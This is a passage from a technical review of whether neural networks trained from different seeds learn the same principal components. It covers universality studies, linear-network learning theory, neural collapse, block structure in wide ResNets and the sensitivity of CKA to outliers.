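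For each channel in each layer they examined, Chen and Bonner kept only the highest activation anywhere in the image, which discards information about position. They computed principal components from the responses to 72,128 photographs and kept all 36,596 across layers and networks. They then used a separate set of 872 photographs to predict each component's scores from a weighted sum of another network's activations. A component's universality is the median correlation between predicted and actual scores across the other 19 networks. It is near 1 if all the other networks contain the same pattern and near 0 if the pattern is specific to one network.

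The scores ranged from 0 to 1, but most were close to 0. This is the clearest evidence that networks from different seeds share only a small subset of their components. These shared, or universal, components were not confined to early layers.

It is less certain whether the universal components are also the large ones. Chen and Bonner expect so, but they focus on comparing networks with brain scans and report the role of component rank only indirectly. A component's universality had a correlation of 0.61 with how well brain activity predicted the component. This fell to 0.29 after controlling for the component's rank in the spectrum, so rank must be related to both quantities. If it correlated equally strongly with both, its correlation with universality would be about 0.67 in size, by the formula for partial correlations. This suggests that large components strongly tend to be the shared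 ones, with many exceptions, but the published correlations can't confirm the assumption of equal strength.

Chen and Bonner's test is lenient because it predicts each component from all of the other network's layers at once. A component in a late layer therefore counts as shared even if the other network has it only in an early one. However, 872 images are few for fitting a regression on a whole network's activations, and small components are the hardest to predict from limited data, so some of them may look more idiosyncratic than they are. Regression can't be the only reason for the pattern, though, because universality varied in much the same way when Chen and Bonner matched components one to one without it.

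Some components were also universal among 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18, because photographs have regularities that survive even random filters. Sharing a component therefore does not show that two trained networks learned it. But brain activity predicted the shared components of trained networks much better than those of untrained ones.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) studies the same question using the networks' weights. Each neuron has a list of weights on the previous layer's outputs, and one can compute the covariance matrix of these lists over all neurons in a layer. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the layer's neurons collectively weight most strongly. As with the v vectors of a representation, one can't compare these directions directly between networks.

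To compare the weights of two networks, Guth and Ménard first found the rotation that brings one network's activations in the previous layer as close as possible to the other's. They applied this rotation to the weights and then computed the cosine between each eigenvector of one network and each eigenvector of the other. They used a version of VGG in which the spatial filters are fixed in advance and training adjusts only how the channels combine. The networks classified ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

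When only the initial weights differed, the leading eigenvectors of the two networks were very similar, and the number of relevant eigenvectors grew with depth. In a pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the classification performance came from the ranks at which Guth and Ménard could detect a correlation between the networks. This indicates that, at least for the weights, the networks share the components that account for most of their performance, which the 2019 paper did not show.

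Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, and the plots use their darkest shade for any cosine at least five times as large. In 400 dimensions, that threshold is 0.25, which is far too large to be chance but still puts the two directions more than 75 degrees apart. The plots therefore show how far down the ranks agreement is detectable, but they don't show that the eigenvectors coincide.

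The lack of agreement at lower ranks is also hard to interpret, because two networks could share weak directions that this method doesn't detect. A layer has a limited number of neurons, so its weight covariance is a noisy estimate, and random initial weights also contribute to it. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, Guth and Ménard treat an eigenvalue as noise unless it exceeds four times the initial variance.

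Replacing the true labels with random ones had a much larger effect than changing the seed. Networks trained on random labels had similar encodings in the first five layers, even when their labels differed. But their similarity to networks trained on the true labels was only about 0.2, where 0 is the value for randomly rotated weights. The photographs alone therefore don't determine which directions in the weights become large.

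### Scale, training time and unfamiliar images

The 2019 argument also depends on the shared components having similar eigenvalues. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, provide some evidence on this, although that was not their aim. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds and fitted three kinds of map from one network's activations to the other's: any linear map, a rotation or reflection, and a reordering of the neurons. They scored each map by the correlation between the mapped activations and the real ones, on images they had not used to fit the map.

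A linear map can stretch or shrink each direction, while a rotation preserves the variances, so the linear map should do much better if two networks have the same components with very different eigenvalues. It did only slightly better, both in four convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet and in vision transformers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the variability between seeds is rotation.

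The small gap between the scores for the linear map and the rotation rules out large differences in eigenvalues among the main components, but it is compatible with moderate ones. Suppose two networks share two components, with variances of 4 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 4 in the second. A linear map gives a perfect correlation, while the best rotation gives 0.8 if the correlation is computed over all neurons together. If the variances are instead 3 and 2 in one network and 2 and 3 in the other, the rotation gives 0.98, so a swap in the order of two components of similar size would barely change the score.

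Reordering the neurons gave lower scores. In the convolutional networks, the scores usually fell further when Kapoor and colleagues first rotated one network at random, so individual neurons share something across seeds that comparing Gram matrices does not detect. In the vision transformers, a random rotation made no difference.

Like Mehrer and colleagues, they found the strongest agreement in the earliest layers and a gradual decline with depth, although scores in the deeper layers stayed above 0.5. Compared with untrained networks, trained networks had average rotation scores that were 145 per cent higher in the first half of the network and 494 per cent higher in the second half. Scores in the very first convolutional layers hardly changed, because those layers already agreed before training.

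Most of this increase happened within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. Agreement then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly. To check whether the increase only reflected the networks passing through the same stages at the same time, Kapoor and colleagues compared each stage of one network with the finished version of the other. They found the same early jump.

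Mehrer and colleagues had found a similar pattern for distances, with a steeper decline. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was highest after the first pass through the data and then fell until about the fiftieth of 350 passes. Over training, consistency and accuracy in that layer had a correlation of −0.91, so the networks' distances became less alike as the networks got better at the task. Distances between class averages were more consistent than distances between single images throughout, but followed a similar course.

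Kapoor and colleagues argue that agreement comes mainly from the data and architecture rather than from the final solution to the task. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a network can learn a lot about its task in a single pass through more than a million labelled photographs.

Agreement also depends on the images used. Kapoor and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet with 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Early layers agreed about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, but later layers agreed less, especially on the sets where the networks were least accurate. Since u vectors are defined on a particular set of examples, two networks can share a component on one set of images and not on another. Chen and Bonner trained on Tiny ImageNet but tested on photographs from another collection,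 so they may have found fewer shared components than they would have on images from the training set.

### Models that differ in more than the seed

In a study of 162 different vision models, Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a pattern contributed to a model's similarities and how widely it recurred in other models. Across all the models' patterns, 50 per model, the correlation was 0.01. Pooling the patterns could hide a relationship within individual models, but the median correlation within models was only 0.08.

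The patterns are non-negative factors, not principal components. Each factor gives every photograph a score of zero or more, so it works like a group that photographs belong to in varying degrees, and these groups can overlap. A large principal component that separates animals from vehicles might become two factors, one for animals and one for vehicles, neither especially large.

The researchers' choice of factors also narrows the comparison. The 50 factors are those that together reconstruct the table best, so all of them are fairly important. The near-zero correlation means that importance doesn't predict universality among these 50, but it doesn't measure how they compare with the long tail of weaker structure they leave out. The seed studies mainly compared a few large components with a great many small ones.

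Mahner and colleagues also computed their similarities with the exponential function of distance that Kornblith and colleagues used for their narrow and wide bandwidths, choosing the bandwidth separately for each model. This function reduces the influence of large distances, so the table depends less on the largest components than a Gram matrix does. For these reasons, the result is not a direct test of the 2019 claim.

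Their results do agree with those of Mehrer and colleagues about what models share. The photographs came from 1,854 categories of object, with 12 in each. In the most universal tenth of the factors, about 78 per cent of the variance was between categories, while in the least universal tenth, about 71 per cent was within categories. Whether the models are copies from different seeds or different designs, they tend to represent the relations between kinds of objects similarly and the relations between individual pictures differently.

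Even the most universal factors were far from identical across models. The universality score is the average squared cosine between matched factors, corrected for chance, and the highest was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model with a different random start gave a median of 0.84, so the highest score was about 64 per cent of what was realistically possible.

### Language models

There is less evidence about seeds for language models, the subject of most research on current AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues compared sentence representations across several copies of Pythia-160m, an openly available language model with 160 million parameters, trained from different seeds. The sentences came from a sentence-similarity benchmark. Rotations again aligned the representations almost as well as arbitrary linear maps did, and agreement was high in all layers. Agreement peaked after about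 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training and then stayed level or declined slightly, although the model's predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

In language models, a high score for a whole layer may reflect only a few dominant neurons. Timkey and van Schijndel found such neurons in GPT-2. If copies of Pythia also have them, and they respond to something simple like punctuation, the copies could agree almost perfectly even if they shared little else. Kapoor and colleagues checked that their results for image classifiers hold with rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, but they do not report this check for the language models.

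van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the material for a more thorough study. They trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes ten per size with the original. In their runs the seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are combined into training batches, so a difference between two copies could come from either.

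The copies performed similarly, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped during training. The copies' answers to individual multiple-choice questions were less alike, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa reached about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. As with the distances in All-CNN-C, the copies were most alike early in training.

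Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text, from the networks' internal representations. The classifiers did about equally well on every copy, so the researchers describe the representations as similar across seeds. But this only shows that the copies contain the same kinds of information to the same degree. Two networks could both encode parts of speech, one in its largest component and the other in its fiftieth, and the classifiers might do equally well on both. The study measures angles between subspaces only between successive stages of the same run.

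Neither study compares the principal components of language models one by one. The tests that separate large from small components all used image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. Applying their results to today's large language models is an extrapolation that is hard to check, because few developers train the same large model more than once. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public. Their own models are public, so anyone could compare components across ten seeds in models of up to 410 million parameters.

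## Why training from different starting weights gives the same large components

Two networks that differ only in their seeds have the same data, task, design and training procedure, so anything they share must come from these. The best-understood explanation is that in simple networks, gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, learns the strongest patterns in the data first and turns them into the largest components. The proofs cover only linear networks, and even there the result depends on the size of the starting weights.

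### The order of learning in linear regression

In linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs, gradient descent finds the weights fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Each step multiplies the error in the weight on a principal component of the inputs by 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance of the inputs along that component. With a learning rate of 0.05, the factor is 0.5 for a variance of 10 and 0.995 for a variance of 0.1. After ten steps, 0.1 per cent of the error remains along the first direction and 95 per cent along the second.

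The difference between two runs with different starting weights shrinks by the same factors. After ten steps, the runs agree almost perfectly along the high-variance direction but keep 95 per cent of their original difference along the low-variance direction. If the inputs do not vary along some direction, which always happens when there are more input dimensions than examples, training never changes the weight along that direction, so the difference is permanent.

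Kornblith and colleagues use this result to argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations but not stretching. Multiplying the inputs by an invertible matrix preserves the information in them but can change their variances, and therefore what gradient descent learns first. Rotating the inputs does not change the order of learning.

Regression alone cannot explain shared representations, because it has no hidden layer. The order of learning in regression also depends only on the inputs, not on the targets.

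### A network with two linear layers

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed the simplest kind of network with a hidden layer, which has two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. It can compute only what a single layer could, but its learning is still nonlinear because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

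In one example, the inputs are four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose), and the network has to produce the properties of each. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item also has a property of its own.

Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. The four modes here are what all the items have in common, then the contrasts between animals and plants, between the canary and the salmon, and between the oak and the rose. Their singular values are in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1.

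Let c be the strength with which the first layer passes on a mode, and d the strength with which the second layer does. The output then contains the mode with strength a = cd, and training should bring a to s. Under gradient descent, c changes at the rate d(s − a)/τ and d at the rate c(s − a)/τ, where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. If c and d start out about equal, it follows that

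da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

The growth rate is proportional to a itself, so a mode that starts near zero stays there for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at s. If a₀ is the starting strength, the solution is the S-shaped curve

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a starting strength of 0.001, this is 0.46τ for a mode of strength 10 and 3.45τ for a mode of strength 1. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at different times.

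| Time (multiples of τ) | Mode of strength 10 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.46 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.70 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3.45 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network almost finishes learning the strong mode before it makes visible progress on the weak one. Depth causes this order. A network with a single layer of weights, trained on the same data, learns half of every mode by about 0.69τ, whatever the mode's strength.

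The seed affects a mode's starting strength, but the time the mode takes to learn depends only logarithmically on that strength. If the mode of strength 1 starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, it reaches its halfway point only 1.15τ earlier. To get there as early as the mode of strength 10, it would have to start at 0.28, more than a quarter of its final strength. Chance differences in small starting weights can therefore reverse the order in which two modes are learned only if the modes have similar strengths.

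These formulas assume a low learning rate, small starting weights and white inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Because the variances are equal, the order of learning depends on how strongly the inputs predict the outputs, rather than on input variance as in linear regression.

### How strong modes become large components

Saxe and colleagues also solved for the hidden layer. Write its representation as a table H with one row per item. Then

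H = P√A Rᵀ,

where the columns of P are the modes' patterns across the items, A is the diagonal matrix of current strengths, and R is a rotation or reflection. The starting weights determine R, and since random weights have no preferred direction, any rotation is as likely as any other. The individual neurons therefore respond differently in every run. But rotations cancel in the Gram matrix, so

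HHᵀ = PAPᵀ.

The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix are the item patterns, and the eigenvalues are the strengths. Once training is complete, two networks that started with small weights have the same components with the same eigenvalues, and the strongest mode is the largest component. The 2019 argument left out the condition that the eigenvalues must match as well as the patterns, which this result supplies.

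In the four-item example, centring removes the mode that all items share. The contrast between animals and plants then accounts for 46 per cent of the variance in the hidden layer, and the other two contrasts account for 27 per cent each. In the output layer, the eigenvalues are the squares of the strengths, so the same contrast accounts for 60 per cent.

Saxe and colleagues prove that if the items form a tree, as biological species do, broad distinctions have higher strengths than fine ones, though they also construct datasets where a finer level is stronger. This ordering would explain why networks trained from different seeds agree more about classes than about individual images. It also fits Mehrer and colleagues' finding that distances in the last layer agreed most after the first pass through the data, when a few strong modes would dominate. It does not explain why agreement then fell,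 because in a linear network the weaker modes should agree too once the network has learned them.

### When the starting weights are large

In one experiment in the same paper, the agreement disappeared when the starting weights were large. Saxe and colleagues trained four networks, each with 32 hidden neurons, on the four items. The first layer's starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001 in two of the networks and 0.5 in the other two. The two networks with small starting weights ended with nearly identical Gram matrices. The two with large starting weights learned the same function as each other, but their Gram matrices differed.

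The equations for c and d imply that c² and d² both grow at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. The imbalance between the layers, c² − d², therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

For a mode of strength 4, suppose one network starts with c = 3 and d = 0, and another with c = 0 and d = 3. Both end with cd = 4, so their outputs are the same. But c², the component's eigenvalue in the hidden layer, ends at 10.5 in the first network and 1.5 in the second. If the starting values are a hundred times smaller, c² ends within 0.001 of 4 in both.

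Large random weights also mix the modes. As in the argument about invertible matrices, the second layer can undo any invertible matrix Q that we apply to the first layer's weights. The hidden layer's Gram matrix becomes

HHᵀ = P√A QᵀQ√A Pᵀ,

which differs from PAPᵀ unless QᵀQ acts as the identity on the learned modes. For example, if two modes have strengths 9 and 1, a Q that divides the first by three and multiplies the second by three gives them eigenvalues of 1 and 9. The weaker mode is now the largest component, although the network computes exactly the same function.

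This Q increases the sum of the squared weights in the two layers from 20 to about 91. Saxe and colleagues prove that, among all weights that compute a given function, the sum of squares is smallest exactly when Q is a rotation or reflection. Training from small weights comes close to this minimum, so the seed determines only which rotation or reflection Q is close to.

With four inputs, the larger setting, a standard deviation of 0.5, gives a variance of one over the number of inputs, which is a common default. The proof that Gram matrices agree therefore doesn't directly cover networks trained in the usual way.

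The proof is more relevant to networks trained with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay in the equations, c² − d² decays exponentially, so the imbalance from the seed fades if training lasts long enough. Weight decay also lowers every mode's final strength by the same amount and eliminates modes weaker than that, which makes the large components more dominant.

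### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, dropped the assumptions of white inputs and small starting weights. For any dataset, they derived every pair of weight matrices that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck.

Most of these solutions put almost no restriction on the hidden representation. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items in the shape of an elephant in the hidden layer, and the network still solved its task. One cannot reliably infer anything about the task from the Gram matrix of such a network.

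Two kinds of solution do each have a unique Gram matrix. One has the smallest sum of squared weights, as in the earlier theory. The other has the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. If the inputs are white, the two solutions are the same. Otherwise their Gram matrices can differ, because the solution with the smallest weights also reflects correlations among the inputs. So two networks that compute the same function can have different distances between their hidden representations, even if each network is minimal in one of these two ways.

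Braun and colleagues then looked for a reason why a network would end up with one of these special solutions. They found that robustness to noise in the weights requires one. Hidden activations amplify noise in the output weights, and the output weights amplify noise in the first layer, so the expected damage is smallest when hidden activations and output weights are both small. This condition defines the second kind of special solution. Good performance on new data does not require a special solution, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, which depends only on the function that the network computes.

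Braun and colleagues' analysis implies that networks trained from different seeds agree because their solutions have low norm or resist noise, not because they solve the task well. Ordinary training plausibly favours such solutions, since weight decay directly penalises large weights and gradient descent on random batches is noisy. But the analysis covers only which solutions exist, so whether training finds these ones remains open.

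Researchers could not derive all the solutions for nonlinear networks, so they ran experiments on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. The neurons used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Starting from the trained network, the researchers changed the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same.

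Other experiments altered networks without changing the function they compute, for example by duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights, or by adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Without noise, the altered networks made no more errors on test images than the originals. With noise in the weights, they got worse faster than the originals, although duplication did less damage because the noise partly averages out. So nonlinear networks, like linear ones, can compute the same function with different representations. No one has proved that two independently trained nonlinear networks must have the same Gram matrix.

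### What the labels fix in the last hidden layer

For classifiers, we can calculate the hidden layer's Gram matrix in the second kind of special solution. Suppose there are K classes with m examples each, and the network has one output per class and enough inputs to fit every label exactly. Braun and colleagues' formula gives the Gram matrix as the matrix square root of a table that has a 1 for every pair of examples with the same label and a 0 for every other pair. The Gram matrix therefore has 1/√m for pairs in the same class and 0 for all other pairs.

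All examples of a class therefore have the same hidden representation, and the classes are all equally far apart. After centring, the layer has exactly K − 1 principal components, all with equal variance.

Deep nonlinear classifiers approach the same arrangement in their last hidden layer when training continues long after they classify every training example correctly. Researchers call this neural collapse. Proofs of neural collapse cover idealised models, such as one that treats the last hidden layer's activations as free variables instead of computing them from the images. For complete networks, the evidence comes from experiments, and the effect is clearest for training images and for classes of equal size.

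Networks trained from two different seeds learn from the same labels, so neural collapse would give them the same subspace with K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which gives nine dimensions, close to the ten or so that Kornblith and colleagues found two networks to share just before the output. Neural collapse also explains why the networks disagree about individual images. The labels don't specify how images within a class should differ, so any remaining variation among them can depend on the seed.

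If this is the right explanation, the number of shared dimensions in that layer should grow with the number of classes, to about 99 for 100 classes. Researchers could test this by training pairs of networks on the same images with coarser or finer labels. They would have to compare whole subspaces, because the K − 1 eigenvalues are equal.

Complete collapse would also make the agreement uninformative, because the shared components would only reproduce the labels. The distances between classes would not show that cats are more like dogs than like trucks. Collapse also explains little about earlier layers, where networks trained from different seeds agree more. The explanation does not directly apply to language models, which typically choose between many more tokens than a layer has neurons and often must assign substantial probability to several continuations.

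### Very wide networks

Two very wide networks initialised from different seeds can have the same components before any training. Each entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over neurons. In the first layer of an untrained network, the neurons are independent random samples, so the average over m of them approaches a value that is the same for every seed, with an error proportional to 1/√m. For example, if two perpendicular inputs of equal length pass through a linear layer with normally distributed weights, the expected inner product of their hidden representations is zero. With 32 neurons, the actual inner product is typically about 18 per cent of the squared length of either representation, and with 10,000 neurons it is about 1 per cent. A similar argument applies to later layers and to nonlinear neurons.

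Researchers have also analysed training in the limit of infinite width. In the best-known version of this limit, each weight moves so little that the hidden layers' Gram matrices don't change, but the small movements together are enough to fit the data. The outputs then follow much the same rule as in linear regression, so the network first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a fixed table of similarities between examples. Jacot and colleagues published this result in 2018, and Kornblith and colleagues cite it to support their claim that scale matters for training.

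Infinitely wide networks and networks with large starting weights both keep their starting weights, but only the infinitely wide ones agree across initialisations. Width probably explains the difference. The random part of the Gram matrix averages out over infinitely many neurons, but not over the 32 in the experiment by Saxe and colleagues.

Width may also explain why the large components agree best. By the Davis–Kahan bound, a small random change in the Gram matrix can rotate a component far only if its eigenvalue is close to a neighbour's. Small components usually have closer neighbours, so the same change can rotate them far while leaving the large ones almost unchanged. This applies to any small random change, including traces of the starting weights that survive training. It can therefore explain why small components agree less, which the theory of small starting weights can't do by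 itself because it predicts that fully trained networks agree on every mode.

The infinite-width limit can explain why untrained networks share some components, and part of why similarity rises with width. It cannot explain most of the agreement between trained networks of ordinary size, because in this limit the hidden representation does not depend on the task. In the networks Kapoor and colleagues compared, training increased agreement in the later layers several-fold.

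### Hard tasks and minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from the task instead of the training procedure. They propose that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that both solve it are more likely to be alike. Their theorems cover nonlinear networks that use either ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

The first theorem applies when the activations of two networks, measured before the nonlinear function, match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) in two successive layers. Individual neurons in the earlier layer must then match too, apart from their order and scale. The proof for ReLU uses the fact that a neuron switches on or off when its activation crosses zero, which creates a kink in the next layer's response. An affine map cannot remove a kink or move it to other inputs, so the two networks must have their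 kinks at the same inputs, which forces their neurons to match.

The theorem applies only to neurons that the network uses, meaning that their activations cross zero on the task's inputs and the next layer gives them nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task for a layer as the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of that design can solve it. If a layer has 500 neurons and the task needs at least 400, then at least 80 per cent of the neurons match.

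According to the second theorem, if the final layers of two networks match up to an affine map, and neither network has redundant neurons, then the neurons match in every earlier layer as well. There are exceptions, but weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not be among them. Training does not draw weights this way, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it might favour the exceptions.

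Real networks never match exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version, in which the error can grow by some factor L at each layer. Suppose L is 2, the layers have 512 neurons, and we look five layers back for neurons that match with an accuracy of 0.9. The theorem then guarantees that 98 per cent of the neurons match if the error at the final layer is 0.01, but it gives no guarantee if the error is 0.1. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for any real architecture.

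There is reason to expect L to be large. In earlier measurements of AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds, a linear map related the two networks much better just before each nonlinear function than just after it. One interpretation is that the nonlinear functions make the networks differ more, and the next layer's weights reduce the difference by shrinking the directions in which they differ. But when weights shrink a direction almost to nothing, a small mismatch in one layer can hide a large one in the layer before, so the approximate theorem is weakest where the weights shrink directions most.

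Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both found low rates of matching neurons, which also suggests that real networks don't meet the theorems' conditions. Either these networks have many redundant neurons, or their layers match too loosely for the theorems to apply. Yamins and Nayebi propose, as a conjecture to test, that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of its neurons.

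Even if the neurons did match, the large components might not. In the cats-and-trucks layer, neuron 2 separates the two cats, and this contrast has an eigenvalue of 2, compared with 16 for the contrast between cats and trucks. If a second network has ten copies of neuron 2, each with a tenth of the outgoing weight, it computes the same function as the first with the same kinds of neurons. But in the second network, the contrast between the cats has an eigenvalue of 20 and is the largest component.

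Yamins and Nayebi draw on *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) to split a network's table of similarities into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from redundancies such as copied neurons. The remainder can be large enough to dominate a comparison between networks.

Keeping the weights small would remove this particular ambiguity. When ten copies replace a linear or ReLU neuron, the sum of their squared weights is smallest if each copy has the original incoming and outgoing weights divided by √10. The ten copies together then contribute exactly as much variance as the single neuron did, and the contrast between the cats keeps its eigenvalue of 2.

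## Cases where the largest component differs between seeds

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) provides the main counterexample to the 2019 claim. It studied image classifiers that are large relative to their training data. In many layers of these networks, a single component accounts for most of the variance, and that component differs greatly between seeds.

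### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry information past some layers. The researchers used ten seeds for each size, computed linear CKA between every pair of layers in each network, and plotted the results as a heatmap. In very deep or very wide networks, a long run of layers had a CKA close to 1 with each other. These layers appear as a bright square on the heatmap, a pattern the researchers called block structure.

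Whether a network develops blocks depends on how large it is relative to its training set. Narrower networks also developed them when trained on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10.

Within a block, the first component explains most of the variance, and its u vector stays nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing the first component from each layer before recomputing CKA almost eliminated the block. In networks without a block, the first component explains a small fraction of the variance.

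A large network developed a block with every seed, although the block's size and position varied. But layers in one network's block had very low CKA with layers in another's. Layers outside the blocks were still somewhat similar between seeds. In a small network without a block, CKA between seeds looked much like CKA between the layers of a single network.

The first eigenvalue is much larger than the second, so this disagreement can't come from near-equal components swapping places. By the Davis–Kahan bound, the networks' Gram matrices must differ substantially, and so must the distances between images in their representations.

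The result seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that CKA between seeds rises towards 1 as networks get wider. The two studies used different architectures, so width alone evidently doesn't determine whether representations are similar across seeds.

### When CKA depends only on the first component

Linear CKA is the inner product of two centred Gram matrices, divided by the product of their norms. If one component has nearly all the variance, the first network's Gram matrix is approximately λu₁u₁ᵀ and the second's is approximately μw₁w₁ᵀ, where u₁ and w₁ are the first u vectors of the two networks. The inner product of these matrices is λμ(u₁ᵀw₁)² and their norms are λ and μ, so

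CKA ≈ (u₁ᵀw₁)²,

which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose two networks share a hundred equally small components that together account for 10 per cent of the variance, but their large components are unrelated. Their CKA is then about 0.0001. A very low CKA between two blocks shows that their first components differ, but the networks could still share all the others.

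### A few images cause the blocks

In a second paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked at which images produce the first component. In networks with a block, most test images had small scores on it, but a few "dominant datapoints" had scores orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images dominated throughout a block, which explains why its layers have the same first component. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme scores, and their highest-scoring images differed between layers.

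A network's dominant images look alike. They had blue backgrounds in one copy of ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in a copy trained from a different seed. In a network trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of tissue scans, they had clear pink backgrounds.

Dominant images produce activations with very large norms that all point in similar directions. A few such images can account for much of the variance. Suppose that 1 per cent of the images are displaced from the rest in one direction, by ten times the typical length of an ordinary image's centred activation vector. They then contribute about as much variance as all the variation among ordinary images. If 5 per cent of the images are displaced that far, they account for 83 per cent of the total variance.

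The first u vector then mainly separates the dominant images from the others. If 5 per cent of the images dominate in each of two networks, the squared cosine between the networks' first u vectors is 0.003 when the two sets of dominant images don't overlap, and 0.22 when they have half their images in common.

To check that background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white images produced much smaller ones. The other network showed the opposite pattern. Other colours, such as green, did not strongly activate either network.

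The researchers then left the dominant images out of the analysis without retraining the networks. Removing the 10 per cent of images with the largest scores eliminated the block in all three copies of ResNet-164 that they examined, and removing 1 per cent was enough in one copy. Removing the images also worked when they computed CKA with cosine similarity or with the exponential function of distance, although blocks were especially strong with linear CKA.

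These removal experiments compared layers within a network. A natural next step is to remove the dominant images of both networks and compare the networks with each other. If their CKA rose sharply, a few images would account for most of the difference between them.

Alternatively, both networks may respond to blue and to white backgrounds, but with different strengths. They would then have similar u vectors but very different eigenvalues. One could test this by predicting each network's first component from the other network's activations, as Chen and Bonner did for smaller networks. The networks' distances would differ in either case.

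### How the difference develops during training

Block structure appears early in training. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300. But the dominant images kept changing long after that, and for much of training the layers in the block had low similarity to the same layers in the finished network.

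Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to both the starting weights and the order in which the network receives its images. In the linear networks with large starting weights, by contrast, the seed affects the result only through the starting weights.

This difference between seeds is hard to reconcile with the theory of linear networks with small starting weights, but deep ResNets don't meet the theory's conditions. Several background colours may be about equally easy to amplify, with small early differences determining which one grows. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

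### CKA and outliers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how much a few examples can affect linear CKA. They took a representation and a copy of it, and moved some of the copy's examples a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit that they calculated exactly. When only one of n examples moves, the limit is

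(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖²/m) · √D,

where ‖x‖² is the squared length of that example's original activation vector and m is the average squared length over all examples. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many components have a substantial share of the variance.

With 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 100 and an image of average length, the limit of CKA is 0.001. This indicates almost no similarity between the two representations, although 9,999 of the images have not moved relative to each other. The network's output need not change, because the next layer can have zero weight in the direction of the move.

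The limit requires an extreme outlier. In the same example, if the image moves in a direction in which the other images don't vary, CKA is still about 0.71 at 32 times the typical length and falls to 0.10 at 100 times. A hundred images moving together need to go only a tenth as far to have the same effect. Dominant datapoints are such a group, so they can change CKA while being much less extreme than a single outlier would have to be.

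Measures based on the order of distances limit this effect. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) takes triples of examples A, B and C, and uses the proportion for which A is closer to the same one of B and C in both networks. The expected proportion is one half for independent representations, provided ties are rare.

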